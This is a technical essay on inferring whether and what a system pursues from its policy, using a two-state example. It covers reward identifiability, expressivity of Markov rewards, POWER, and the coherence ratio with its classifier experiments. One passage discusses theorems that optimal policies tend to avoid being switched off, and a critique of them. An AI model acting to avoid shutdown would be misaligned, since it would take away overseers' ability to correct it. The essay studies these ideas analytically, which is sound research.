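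For "go to A" with γ = 0.9, let Ψ(A) = 10 and Ψ(B) = 9. The reward must then be 1 for staying in A and 0 for moving from B to A. It can be anything below 10 − 8.1 = 1.9 for moving from A to B, and anything below 9 − 8.1 = 0.9 for staying in B. We could therefore set the reward to 1.8 for leaving A and 0.8 for staying in B. In both states, the action that "go to A" doesn't take would then have the larger immediate reward, but "go to A" would still be the only optimal policy. To find the goal that a transition reward expresses, one has to solve for the optimal policy, because comparing immediate rewards can suggest the opposite goal.

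Optimal behaviour shows which actions are best but not by how much. Mistakes can show the size of the difference. A Boltzmann-rational system chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's value, so the more value a mistake loses, the less often the system makes it. Skalse and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment, its policy determines the reward up to potential shaping. With γ = 0.9 and the standard amount of noise (an inverse temperature of 1), such a system would stay in A about 71 per cent of the time if a exceeded b by 1, and about 86 per cent if it exceeded b by 2. With a trivial reward it would choose at random, so an observer could tell that the reward was trivial.

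The inference is reliable only if the model of mistakes is accurate. Skalse and colleagues warn that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-rational. The model is harder to justify for a system that may not be an agent, because it assumes that the system makes its errors in pursuing a reward.

### Sets of acceptable policies

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start from the policies and ask whether a suitable reward exists. They imagine a designer who can choose any non-empty set of deterministic policies as the ones she would accept from a learning system. In their main definition, a reward realises the set if all the acceptable policies have the same value from the start state and every other policy has a lower value. The reward can depend only on the current transition.

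Abel and colleagues prove that some of these sets cannot be realised by any reward. Their main example has two states and two actions, and Alice accepts only the two policies that take each action in exactly one state. In the running example, these are "go to A" and "go to B". Any reward that makes both optimal from every state makes all four policies optimal, as with the pair "stay everywhere" and "always move". They note that no reward realises the set in their example, whether policies are judged from the start state or from every state.

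In another of their examples, Alice accepts one policy but rejects a second that differs from it only in a state that neither ever reaches. Both policies have the same value from the start state, so no reward can separate them, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also explains. This problem disappears if policies are judged by their value from every state.

An observer could get a set of policies by watching many copies of one system. Suppose that half the robots of one make always return to A and the other half always return to B. A single reward that makes both policies optimal also makes "stay everywhere" and "always move" optimal, so it can't explain why no robot follows those two. The better explanation is that the robots have two different rewards.

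### Counting the sets that a reward can realise

When policies have to be optimal from every state, we can say exactly which sets of policies are the optimal set for some reward. A policy is optimal from every state if and only if it takes an optimal action in every state. The set of optimal policies is therefore a product set, which means we can build it by choosing a non-empty set of allowed actions for each state separately and taking all the policies that use only allowed actions.

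With transition rewards, every product set is the optimal-policy set of some reward. As in the construction that makes a single policy optimal, the reward is 0 for every allowed action and −1 for every other action. Every policy in the product set then has a return of 0 from every state, and any other policy has a negative return from at least one state.

It remains to count the product sets. If there are |A| actions in each state, there are 2^|A| − 1 non-empty sets of allowed actions to choose from. The choices in the |S| states are independent, and different choices give different sets of policies, so the total is

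(2^|A| − 1)^|S|.

The argument doesn't depend on how the actions lead from state to state, so it also covers environments with random transitions.

In the two-state environment, the formula gives 3² = 9, so transition rewards realise nine of the 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty sets of the four policies.

| | Only stay is optimal in B | Only move is optimal in B | Both are optimal in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only stay is optimal in A** | stay everywhere | go to A | stay everywhere, go to A |
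| **Only move is optimal in A** | go to B | always move | go to B, always move |
| **Both are optimal in A** | stay everywhere, go to B | go to A, always move | all four |

State rewards realise only three of these: "go to A" alone, "go to B" alone, and all four policies together. The six sets that no transition reward realises are the pair of "go to A" and "go to B", the pair of "stay everywhere" and "always move", and the four sets of three policies.

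One of the sets of three matches an ordinary goal, which is for a system to eventually settle in one place, no matter where. "Stay everywhere", "go to A" and "go to B" all achieve this, but no reward makes exactly these policies optimal. Abel and colleagues also consider a weaker definition, which requires only that every acceptable policy be better than every unacceptable one. A reward of 1 for staying and 0 for moving meets this definition. With γ = 0.9, the three policies that settle have values of 9 or 10 from each state, while "always move" has a value of 0. However, this reward also favours settling sooner, which the goal doesn't require.

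Judging policies only from the start state changes the list. If the system starts in A, "stay everywhere" and "go to A" always tie, so they count as one option. Transition rewards can rank that option, "go to B" and "always move" in any order, including ties, which gives 2³ − 1 = 7 sets. The set of policies that settle becomes realisable, because "go to A" never reaches B from A and its mistake of leaving B no longer counts against it. The set containing only "go to A" is no longer realisable, because "stay everywhere" always ties with it.

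In larger environments, only a tiny fraction of policy sets are realisable. With four states and three actions there are 81 policies and more than 10²⁴ non-empty sets of them, but only 7⁴ = 2,401 are product sets. Abel and colleagues ran most of their experiments in environments of this size, using the start-state definition. At each setting they drew 200 random sets and checked whether a reward existed for each one. In nearly every setting, some sets had none. They also found that sets were harder to realise when their policies were less alike. Similarly, two policies form a product set only if they differ in exactly one state. The four grid-world policies that each always move in one direction differ in every state. If these directions are the only actions, a reward that makes all four policies optimal makes every policy optimal.

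A linear programme can find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It compares the acceptable policies with the policies that differ from one of them by a single action, and it needs rewards that can take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that a version limited to finitely many values, in which the designer specifies comparisons between policies, is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. Restricting rewards to a few values can therefore make them much harder to find, though it may make them easier to read.

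Any finite environment with at least two states that have two actions each has a set of acceptable policies that no such reward can express. With only one state, every non-empty set of actions is a product set, and a reward realises it. Abel and Ho therefore slightly overstate the limitation when they write, in their summary of these results, that every finite environment has such an inexpressible set.

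### Beyond a single reward for each transition

This limitation disappears if the reward is a list of numbers instead of a single number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that for any set of deterministic policies, some reward of this kind characterises it. This is useful for a designer such as Alice, but it also means that an observer can't treat any such set as evidence that the system has no goals.

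*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the conditions that preferences must meet for a reward to represent them, even when the system sees only a stream of observations. These are the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a fifth axiom that governs delay. They apply to a whole ranking of policies, including those the system never follows, so an observer who has seen only one policy can't check them.

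Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, argue that reward maximisation is not enough to explain some intelligent behaviour. They focus on cases where a system's current observations do not contain everything it needs, so the Markov assumption fails. People in this position arrange their desks before starting work or write things in a notebook, and expert Tetris players rotate pieces on the screen instead of in their heads. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute such actions to a drive towards "coherence", by which they mean a good fit between a system and its surroundings, not optimality for a reward. They accept that these actions may well increase reward, but claim that reward does not drive the actions.

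The claim is compatible with the results above. If the contents of the notebook count as part of the state, then some reward makes writing in it optimal, just as some reward makes any other policy optimal. Deciding what drives the writing would require evidence about how the system learned to write in the notebook or what happens inside the system, and a policy contains neither. This notion of coherence also does not distinguish the four policies of the two-state environment, because the system there always knows its state. Harutyunyan and colleagues treat that as a special case in which the fit is automatic, and they leave the full mathematical theory to later work.

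### Watching a system in several environments

Psychologists move the water in a maze to find out whether a rat was running to that spot out of habit or because it wanted the water. As Abel and Ho explain, if the rat soon stops running to the old spot, they take this as evidence that it had a goal. The same idea can narrow down the rewards that fit a system's behaviour.

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) study rewards that depend only on the state, and let the observer choose the environments. They separate the ambiguity that experiments can remove from the ambiguity that always remains. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which policies are optimal in any environment, so they treat all such versions as one reward, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A constant reward also fits every observation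 in every environment. All other ambiguity comes from too few observations, because any two rewards that still differ after rescaling have different optimal policies in some environment.

In the two-state environment, rescaling leaves only (1, 0), (0, 1) and the zero reward, so an observer has nothing more to learn about a system with a non-trivial reward. With a third state, C, the observer can learn more. Suppose A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and C has an unknown reward x between them. A system that goes to A from every state gives no information about x, but the observer can build a second environment in which the system starts in C and either stays there forever or takes a gamble. The gamble leads permanently to A with probability p and to B otherwise, so gambling is better exactly when p is greater than x. If the system gambles at p = ½, then x is at most ½, and the observer can try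 p = ¼ next. Each experiment halves the range, so ten experiments determine x to within a thousandth.

Amin and Singh prove that if the observer can choose any transitions, a small, logarithmically growing number of experiments is enough in general. If only certain environments are available, picking the most informative one each time does nearly as well as the best possible selection. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses several tasks, aiming to act well on new ones.

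Their definition of success lets the observer return any answer for a system whose reward is constant, because such a system could by chance behave as if it had a non-trivial reward, and nobody could then tell. This exception is reasonable if the aim is to recover a reward that we already believe exists. But a test of agency has to address the case it leaves out, so the observer has to argue instead that a system with a constant reward would be unlikely to behave so consistently.

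Testing a system in several environments can, however, show that it is not pursuing any state reward. After the button swap described earlier, a system that keeps pressing the buttons that used to lead to A ends up in B. Going to A is optimal only if a ≥ b, and going to B only if b ≥ a, so only constant rewards fit both. If the system instead changes its button presses and still ends up in A, every reward with a > b still fits, and its behavior looks more like pursuing a goal than following a habit.

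This test works only if the reward depends on the state alone. If the reward can also depend on which button the system presses, a reward of 0 for the usual button and −1 for the other makes the habit optimal before and after the swap, and in every other environment with the same states and buttons. If it can depend on the button and the next state together, the swap does not narrow the possible rewards. Pressing "stay" in A never led to B before the swap, so earlier behaviour does not constrain the reward for that transition. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can have any expected value for an action whose consequences have changed.

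Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, obtain stronger results by assuming that the reward depends only on the state and the action, and that the system trades reward against randomness in a known way. They show that a single policy then leaves exactly one free number per state. In the two-state environment, the reward has four entries and the policy gives two probabilities, so two numbers remain free. These act as a potential, so at γ = 0.9 the disguised zero reward from above produces completely random behaviour, as the true zero reward does. At γ = 0.5, the disguised reward makes the system favour A, while the true zero reward still produces random behaviour. Observing the same system at both discount factors determines all four rewards up to a constant, and so does observing it before and after the button swap.

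Even a fully identified reward may be a reward for pressing particular buttons. The method of Cao and colleagues would correctly recover such a reward from the habitual system if the system sometimes pressed the wrong button in the way this model predicts. Whether that reward counts as a goal depends on what the observer is willing to call a goal, and observing more environments does not settle this.

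## Scoring a policy by the share of rewards it is optimal for

Every policy is optimal for some transition reward, but some policies are optimal for far more rewards than others. An observer could draw rewards at random, note which policies are optimal for them, and treat the frequent ones as typical of systems that pursue rewards. This is one way to apply Grace's point about probability. The results depend on how the observer draws the rewards, and in the two-state environment, changing only that can make the least often optimal policy the most often optimal.

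### Optimality probability

The mathematics comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which fixes an environment and a probability distribution over state rewards. The optimality probability of an action in a given state is the probability that at least one optimal policy takes that action there, for a reward function drawn from that distribution. A whole course of behaviour also has an optimality probability, and Turner and colleagues represent the behaviour by its visit distribution, which lists the discounted number of visits to each state. For example, with two states A and B, a discount factor of γ = ½ and a start in A, "stay everywhere" makes 2 discounted visits to A and none to B, "go to B" makes 1 to each, and "always move" makes 4/3 to A and 2/3 to B. The return is the sum over states of discounted visits times reward.

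"Always move" is never the only optimal policy for a state reward, because its list of visits is a weighted average of the other two lists, with weight 1/3 on staying in A and 2/3 on going to B. Its return is the same weighted average of their returns, so it can't exceed both. Turner and colleagues call such behaviour dominated.

The shape of the environment makes some actions optimal for more rewards than others. Suppose we add a start state with two actions. "On" leads to A, where the usual choices begin, and "off" leads to a state O that the system can never leave. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to A, B and O. If γ is above ½, "off" is optimal only for the two assignments that give O the 3, and "on" is optimal for the other four. If γ is below ½, "off" is also optimal when A gets 1, B gets 3 and O gets 2, because the system has to pass through A first and the reward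 in B comes too late. Each action is then optimal for three assignments, so "off" never gets a majority.

It can't get one because the system could treat A as it would treat O. If "off" is strictly better, O must have a higher reward than A, since otherwise the system could do at least as well by staying in A. If the rewards of O and A are swapped, the system can stay in A and collect what O used to give, while O gives less. Each deal that favours "off" therefore has a partner that favours "on". Turner and colleagues prove a general version, which is roughly that if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward favour the first action as the second. If the state rewards are independent draws from one distribution, all rearrangements are equally likely, so the first action is at least as likely to be favoured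 as the second. In the example, "on" is optimal with a probability near ½ when γ is close to 0 and near 2/3 when γ is close to 1.

The same paper defines the POWER of a state as the best return achievable from that state, averaged over random rewards. The calculation excludes the state's own first reward and multiplies the result by (1 − γ)/γ. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, POWER is 2/3 in A and B, where the system can pick the better of two states, and 1/2 in O.

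Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that these counts depend on how many states the modeller includes. Turner and colleagues had applied their theorems to AI systems that their makers can switch off. Being off is a state like O, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the system can move between but never leave, where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of all the other options, so by the same theorem, most rearrangements favour entering it. Accepting this result would give us an easy way to keep such systems harmless. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, but that means giving up the style of counting that produced the original result.

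If we split O into three states that the system can move between freely, "off" is optimal with probability 3/5 when γ is close to 1, up from 1/3. The split changes only how finely we describe being off. Any score that counts rewards has this weakness of depending on how we describe the states.

### The coherence ratio

*Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, published in March 2024, uses this kind of count to test policies for coherence. Xu, Ngo and Soto start from the intuition that a coherent system is close to optimal for some objective. They reject "optimal for a simple reward" as the criterion because policies and rewards don't match one to one. Knowing that a policy meets it doesn't show how many rewards the policy is optimal for, or whether most other policies are equally optimal for the same reward.

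Sampling handles both problems, because each reward counts in proportion to its probability and tied policies share that probability. Xu, Ngo and Soto describe three ways to draw a policy:

- Random-policy sampling (UPS, for "uniform policy sampling") gives every policy the same probability.
- Random-reward sampling (URS) draws a reward for each transition uniformly between −1 and 1, then draws one of the policies that are optimal for the result.
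- Sparse-reward sampling (USS) first draws a number k between 1 and the number of transitions. It gives random rewards to k randomly chosen transitions and zero to the rest, then draws an optimal policy.

The third scheme uses sparsity as a proxy for simplicity, because a reward function is easier to specify if only a few transitions have a reward. On average, about half of the transitions still have one, so the preference for simplicity is mild.

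The coherence ratio of a policy π is

P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS),

or the same with USS on top. Since UPS gives every policy an equal chance, the ratio is the policy's probability under URS multiplied by the number of policies. The average over all policies is always exactly 1. In the two-state environment the four ratios add up to 4, which is a useful check on the arithmetic below.

Xu and Rivera point out that UPS is equivalent to drawing an optimal policy for the zero reward. The ratio therefore compares a system that has a random reward with one that has the zero reward and breaks ties evenly. This comparison handles rewards made by potential shaping of the zero reward well, since they also make all policies equally likely. But it assumes that a system without a goal behaves at random.

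Estimating the ratio directly is hard. In Xu and Rivera's ten-state environments, a typical policy turns up about once in a million draws. Tiny changes in the reward can also change the set of optimal policies. If two paths to the same place are equally good, a slight bonus on one makes every policy that takes the other suboptimal.

Xu, Ngo and Soto therefore turn the question round. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, draws a policy by URS if it lands heads and by UPS if it lands tails, and shows us only the policy. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the coin landed heads is

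P(URS | π) = P(π | URS) / (P(π | URS) + P(π | UPS)).

Dividing this by the probability of tails cancels the denominator:

P(URS | π) / (1 − P(URS | π)) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS).

The left-hand side is the odds that the policy came from a reward, and the right-hand side is the coherence ratio. A policy with a ratio of 2 has odds of two to one, or a probability of 2/3. A classifier trained on policies labelled by whether they came from a reward can estimate this probability for a new policy, as long as policies with similar features have similar ratios.

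With UPS as the baseline, the ratio can't exceed the number of policies, because no policy has a probability above 1 under URS, though Xu, Ngo and Soto say that the ratio runs from 0 to infinity. In the two-state environment the maximum is 4, and a perfect classifier would never assign a probability above 80 per cent to a policy having come from a reward.

### Random rewards in the two-state environment

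With random state rewards, a and b are equally likely to be the larger, and ties have probability zero. "Go to A" and "go to B" are therefore each the only optimal policy with probability ½, compared with ¼ under UPS. The ratios are 2 for "go to A" and "go to B", and 0 for "stay everywhere" and "always move".

Xu, Ngo and Soto's own version uses transition rewards. Let p be the reward for staying in A, r for staying in B, u for moving from A to B, and v for moving from B to A. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the system compares p with u in A and r with v in B. Each comparison is equally likely to go either way, so each of the four policies has probability ¼ and all four ratios are 1.

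As γ approaches 1, the long-run average reward determines which policy is optimal. Staying in A yields p per step, staying in B yields r, and alternating yields (u + v)/2. "Stay everywhere" can be optimal only if p and r are almost equal, because otherwise leaving the worse state once and remaining in the better one earns more. The probability that p and r are close enough shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1.

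"Always move" is optimal when (u + v)/2 exceeds both p and r. Rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1 doesn't change which policies are optimal, and the probability that p lies below any number between 0 and 1 is then that number. For given u and v, the probability that both p and r lie below (u + v)/2 is therefore the square of (u + v)/2. Averaged over u and v, this square equals the variance of (u + v)/2 plus the square of its mean, which is 1/24 + 1/4 = 7/24. Multiplying by four, the number of policies, gives a ratio of 7/6. "Go to A" and "go to B" share the remaining 17/24 equally, so each has probability 17/48 and a ratio of 17/12.

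For discount factors in between, "always move" is optimal exactly when

p ≤ (u + γv)/(1 + γ) and r ≤ (v + γu)/(1 + γ).

Averaging the product of the two right-hand sides gives a ratio of 1 + 2γ/(3(1 + γ)²). For "stay everywhere" the conditions are

u ≤ p + γ(p − r)/(1 − γ) and v ≤ r − γ(p − r)/(1 − γ),

and a longer integration gives (1 − γ)(3 + 4γ)/(3(1 + γ)). The other two policies split what remains of 4.

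| Random transition rewards | stay everywhere | go to A | go to B | always move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| γ = ½ | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.12 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.17 |
| γ → 1 | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.17 |

At γ = ½ the last three policies tie at 31/27. For smaller positive values of γ, "always move" has the highest ratio. When staying and moving in a state give nearly the same reward, that reward is usually mediocre, so the other state probably offers something better, which favours moving. Switching from state rewards to transition rewards therefore raises "always move" from last place, and whether it ranks first or third depends on the discount factor.

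### A single rewarded transition

The sparsest version of USS sets k = 1, so one transition has a reward and the other three have none. Only the sign of the reward matters, which leaves eight equally likely cases. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, the optimal policies are as follows.

| Rewarded transition | Optimal if positive | Optimal if negative |
|---|---|---|
| stay in A | go to A | go to B, always move |
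| stay in B | go to B | go to A, always move |
| move from A to B | always move | stay everywhere, go to A |
| move from B to A | always move | stay everywhere, go to B |

A positive reward always has one optimal policy, because the system has to collect it as often as it can. When the reward is negative, two policies tie, because the system only has to avoid it and can do anything in the other state. If we split each tie evenly, "stay everywhere" gets two half cases out of the eight, "go to A" and "go to B" each get one whole case and two halves, and "always move" gets two whole cases and two halves. The probabilities are 1/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 3/8, and the ratios are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5.

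"Always move" now ranks first, although it tied for last with a ratio of 0 under state rewards. It does well under sparse rewards because its loop contains two transitions, and a reward on either makes the whole loop worth repeating. Staying in A repeats only one transition. Longer loops benefit more. In a ring of ten states, where the system can either stay or move to the next state, a positive reward on any of the ten moves makes endless circling the only optimal policy. A positive reward for staying in one state favours only the policy that goes to that state and stays there. With k = 1, circling has a ratio of 256.5, going to any particular state has 26.1, and "stay everywhere" has 0.5.

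The full USS scheme also allows larger values of k. The following ratios are limits as γ approaches 1.

| Rewarded transitions | stay everywhere | go to A | go to B | always move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| k = 2 | 0.17 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.33 |
| k = 3 | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.21 |
| k = 4 | 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| k drawn evenly from 1 to 4 | 0.17 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.30 |

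The higher-scoring policy is different at k = 3 and k = 2, and "always move" scores slightly higher overall, though a commenter on the original post had used it as an example of incoherence. Whether "always move" looks like it pursues a goal depends on whether a reward for passing through a door counts as a simple goal. Measured by sparsity, that reward is exactly as simple as a reward for staying in a room.

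Xu, Ngo and Soto warn against reducing k to 1, because most policies would then be optimal for no reward and would often have a ratio of 0. This is true if the single reward has to be positive. When it can be negative, as in their sampling range, every policy is optimal for a penalty on any transition it doesn't take. If ties are split evenly and every state has the same number of actions, with at least two, these penalties contribute exactly ½ to every policy's ratio, however large the environment. The whole ratio of "stay everywhere" in the first row comes from such penalties.

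### Near-optimal policies and intermediate baselines

Real systems are never exactly optimal for a non-trivial reward, so Xu, Ngo and Soto also propose a version that allows for suboptimal policies. They draw a percentage m, favouring high values, and then draw a policy that achieves m per cent of the optimal expected reward. In Xu and Rivera's version, the policy only has to come within a randomly drawn ε of the optimum.

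A policy's return as a percentage of the optimal return is misleading when rewards can be negative. If a and b are both below zero, which happens in a quarter of the draws, the optimal return is also negative, and a return of 50% of the optimum would be higher than the optimum. Adding a constant to all rewards also changes the percentages without changing how the policies rank. One fix is to measure where a policy's return falls between the worst and best possible returns.

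With that repair, and with A and B equally likely as the start, the returns of "stay everywhere" and "always move" are always halfway between the best and worst returns for state rewards. For example, when a = 1, b = 0 and γ = ½, the best policy has a return of 1½, the worst has ½, and these two have 1. An observer who accepts every policy that gets at least halfway will accept three policies for each reward. Drawing evenly among those three gives a ratio of 4/3 for each halfway policy and 2/3 for each of the other two. This reverses the order, because a policy that is mediocre for every reward now scores higher than one that is best for half of them and worst for the rest. The bias towards high percentages guards against this, since the halfway policies overtake the others only if the threshold accepts them more than three quarters of the time.

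A different practical problem arises when reward-optimal policies are so unlike random ones that a classifier can tell them apart with near certainty. Its output then sits close to 0 or 1, and the odds become numerically unstable. As a remedy, both works split the ratio into steps:

P(π | USS) / P(π | UPS) = [P(π | USS) / P(π | URS)] × [P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS)].

Each factor compares two distributions that are more alike. Xu and Rivera also use the first factor as a separate measure, meant to show how sparse a policy's rewards are, given that the policy is already coherent to some degree. This measure fails in the two-state environment. As γ approaches 1, the probability of "stay everywhere" tends to 1/24 under USS and to 0 under URS, so the quotient grows without limit. This policy has the highest ratio on this measure despite having the lowest on both of the others, because the measure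 doesn't require the policy to be coherent in the first place.

The two works suggest further baselines between UPS and USS. Uniform value sampling draws a value for each state between −1 and 1, then a reward that produces those values, then an optimal policy for that reward. Finding an optimal policy is easy because, given the values, we only have to look one step ahead. For state rewards in the two-state environment, the values determine the reward, and the ratios against UPS are again 0, 2, 2 and 0. For transition rewards, many rewards produce the same values, and how to choose among them is left open. If each action is equally likely to be the one that achieves the state's value, all policies are equally likely and the baseline is the same as UPS. Another suggestion, uniform trajectory sampling, draws a random path, then looks for a reward that makes it optimal.

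### What a high ratio is evidence of

Under this ratio, being optimal for many rewards counts as a sign of agency. One could equally say that a policy that suits many purposes has no particular purpose. Xu and Rivera defend the first reading by arguing that a goal-directed policy should be good at many rewards, which would indicate that it can cope with new situations and tasks. They connect this to work by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli on retargetable systems, whose behaviour can be redirected by changing what they aim at.

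A policy is a fixed list of actions, so a new reward can only redirect the procedure that chooses the policy. If we give an optimising procedure rewards of (0, 1) for states A and B instead of (1, 0), it switches from "go to A", which is now the worst policy, to "go to B". If a policy stays optimal when the reward changes, the procedure doesn't have to replace it, so the share of rewards a policy is optimal for doesn't measure how readily the system would change its behaviour.

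The two readings conflict less once we separate whether a system has a goal from what the goal is. As a likelihood ratio, the score is evidence only about whether the system has a goal. A large share doesn't help identify the goal, because observing the policy rules out only the rewards for which it isn't optimal. If one policy were the unique optimum for every reward that could be drawn, it would get the highest possible score, but we could learn nothing from it about which reward the system had. Similarly, recharging helps with almost any task, so if a robot recharges its battery before doing anything else, that is some evidence that it has a task, but we can't infer which one.

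Goals that uniform sampling almost never produces get low scores for the same reason, even when they are ordinary goals. For example, if the difference between A and B matters less to a system than the penalty for moving, the system will follow "stay everywhere", whose ratio under random transition rewards falls to 0 as γ approaches 1.

Thorstad makes a related complaint about counting rearrangements of a reward, which he calls motivationally inert. An agent maximises its own values, not rearrangements of them, so knowing what is optimal for most rearrangements doesn't help much in predicting what it will do. He thinks the most natural defence is that slightly different training could easily have given the agent one of the other rearrangements. The corresponding defence of the coherence ratio is that real systems' rewards are distributed roughly like the sampled ones. Turner and colleagues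 acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward.

The denominator also needs to be justified, because things without goals rarely behave like uniformly random policies. If A is the bottom of a bowl and B is its rim, a marble follows "go to A". It leaves the rim, stays at the bottom and returns there after a push. With state rewards it gets a ratio of 2, the highest of the four. A brick that stays wherever someone puts it gets 0. The ratio can distinguish reward-maximisers from policies chosen uniformly at random, but distinguishing them from objects like the marble would require a baseline that includes such objects.

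### Do short-sighted policies score low?

The ratio might be high even for a myopic system, which cares only about the next step. Such a system also maximises a reward, but it seems much less of an agent, and much less dangerous, than one that plans ahead. Xu, Ngo and Soto argue heuristically that myopic policies will have low ratios, and Xu and Rivera repeat the argument. Suppose a policy is myopic in some state, so that it takes the action with the highest immediate reward there. If the policy is also optimal, that immediate reward must be very high, so many other policies that take the same action in that state will be optimal there too. Because the policy is only one of many, its probability under URS, and hence its ratio, will be low.

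The argument moves from being optimal in one state to being optimal in every state. If the reward for staying in A is large, the best action in A is to stay, and both "stay everywhere" and "go to A" do that. But the best action in B still depends on the other rewards, and with continuous random rewards there is almost always only one policy that is optimal from every state. The full probability of a given reward function therefore goes to one of the two policies.

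Also, whether a policy is myopic depends on the reward function. Any policy is both myopic and optimal for the reward defined from its own actions. So if myopic policies had low ratios for the reason given, all policies would, which is impossible because the average ratio is always 1.

The claim can still be tested on whole populations of systems. Suppose a large number of short-sighted systems each have random transition rewards and always take the action with the higher immediate reward. Their choices in different states are independent and each action is equally likely, so their policies are distributed exactly as under UPS. This holds in every environment with the same number of actions in each state. Whatever discount factor we use for scoring, the average ratio of these systems is exactly 1. For very patient systems in the two-state environment, the average is

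(17/48)(17/12) + (17/48)(17/12) + (7/24)(7/6) = 43/32,

or about 1.34. Patient systems do score higher on average, so there is something to the claim, but the short-sighted ones get an ordinary score rather than a low one.

The score is also a poor guide to any single system. If we give a short-sighted system and a very patient one the same randomly drawn transition rewards, they adopt the same policy in 9 out of 16 draws. They agree most often when "always move" is optimal for the patient system. In 5/7 of those cases, the short-sighted system also always moves, because moving has the higher immediate reward in both states. The share for "go to A" is ½.

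With state rewards, the claim fails completely in this environment. A system that looks only at the reward of the next state goes to the better state and stays there, as a patient system would, and its policy has a ratio of 2. Every state is one step away, so looking further ahead doesn't change the choice. To tell the two kinds of system apart, a test would need an environment where the better state can be reached only through a worse one.

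## Experiments that tell reward-optimal policies from random ones

We can work out the coherence ratio by hand when there are only two states. For larger environments, Xu and his co-authors estimated it with the classifier method described above. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* reported the first attempt in March 2024, and that October Xu and Rivera extended the method to a taxi game and a language model.

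### Ten thousand small environments

Xu, Ngo and Soto generated 10,000 random deterministic MDPs, each with ten states and four actions, and set γ to 0.9. Every state had at least one self-loop. In half of the environments they drew a sparse reward and solved for an optimal policy, and in the other half they drew a policy uniformly. The classifier had to tell the two groups apart without any information about the rewards.

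They tried two kinds of classifier. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The alternative was a small neural network with three layers of 64 units. As inputs they used

- the raw policy, together with the full table of transitions and the discount factor;
- for each start state, the number of steps before the policy begins to repeat itself, and the length of the loop it then repeats;
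- for each start state, whether the policy takes a self-loop there, and the total number of "out-arrows" of the states it passes through, where a state's out-arrows lead to the states one step away.

The table below shows the last two sets of features in the two-state environment. Its final column gives the coherence ratio for random transition rewards at γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Self-loops | Out-arrows from A, from B | Steps before the loop from A, from B | Loop length | Ratio |
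|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay everywhere | 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.12 |
| go to A | 1 | 2, 4 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1.36 |
| go to B | 1 | 4, 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1.36 |
| always move | 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 2 | 1.17 |

In the ten-state environments, self-loops were the most predictive feature, followed by out-arrows and then distance to the loop. Policies with more self-loops were more likely to be random, and policies with more out-arrows were more likely to come from a reward. Xu and Rivera don't state the overall accuracies in the text, but they report that combining features raised accuracy by only about 0.01 to 0.04. The neural network did not do significantly better than logistic regression. Using random rewards on all transitions instead of sparse rewards gave similar results.

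The table suggests why combining features helps little. In the two-state environment, each extra self-loop lowers the total number of out-arrows by two, so the two features carry the same information. Distance to the loop is also a weak feature there, because it is zero for both "stay everywhere" and "always move", even though their ratios are very different.

A commenter on the original post had noticed this weakness. If "do nothing" is the default action, a system enters a loop immediately without going anywhere. The commenter preferred to add up the absolute real parts of the eigenvalues of the policy's transition matrix, which indicate how quickly the system settles, and to count a policy with a low total as coherent. In the two-state environment, the total is 1 for "go to A" and "go to B" and 2 for the other two policies. These totals agree with the ratios for random state rewards, under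 which "always move" scores 0, but not with the ratios in the table.

### Why random policies take more self-loops

In each state, a random policy picks the guaranteed self-loop with probability at least ¼, so it has at least 2.5 self-loops on average. From any start state, it makes at most three moves on average before it gets stuck or returns to a state it has already visited.

An optimal policy has a self-loop only if no alternative gives a higher return. Suppose staying in state s gives r per step, and one action in s gives u and leads to a state where staying gives r′. With γ = 0.9, staying in s forever is worth 10r, while moving once and then staying is worth u + 9r′. Staying in s can be optimal only if r′ exceeds r by no more than (r − u)/9. Since all rewards lie between −1 and 1, this limit is at most 2/9. Each state has up to three other exits, which lead on to more states, and many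 self-loops therefore fail this condition. In the two-state environment at γ = 0.9, policies optimal for random transition rewards have 0.74 self-loops on average, compared with 1 for random policies.

The number of out-arrows rises for the same reason, since a policy that travels to a good loop passes through more states on the way. Xu and Rivera take these correlations as evidence that their measure is connected to power-seeking, because Turner and colleagues had found that optimal policies tend to keep options open. But they chose the features with that theory in mind, and the theory is about optimal policies. The correlations therefore show that the sampling and the classifiers work as expected, but they are not separate evidence that the ratio measures agency.

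### How accurate a classifier can be

Even the best possible classifier makes mistakes, because both ways of drawing a policy can produce the same one. It chooses whichever source produces the policy more often. In the two-state environment with random transition rewards and γ = 0.9, it would label "stay everywhere" random and the other three policies reward-optimal, and would be right 61 per cent of the time.

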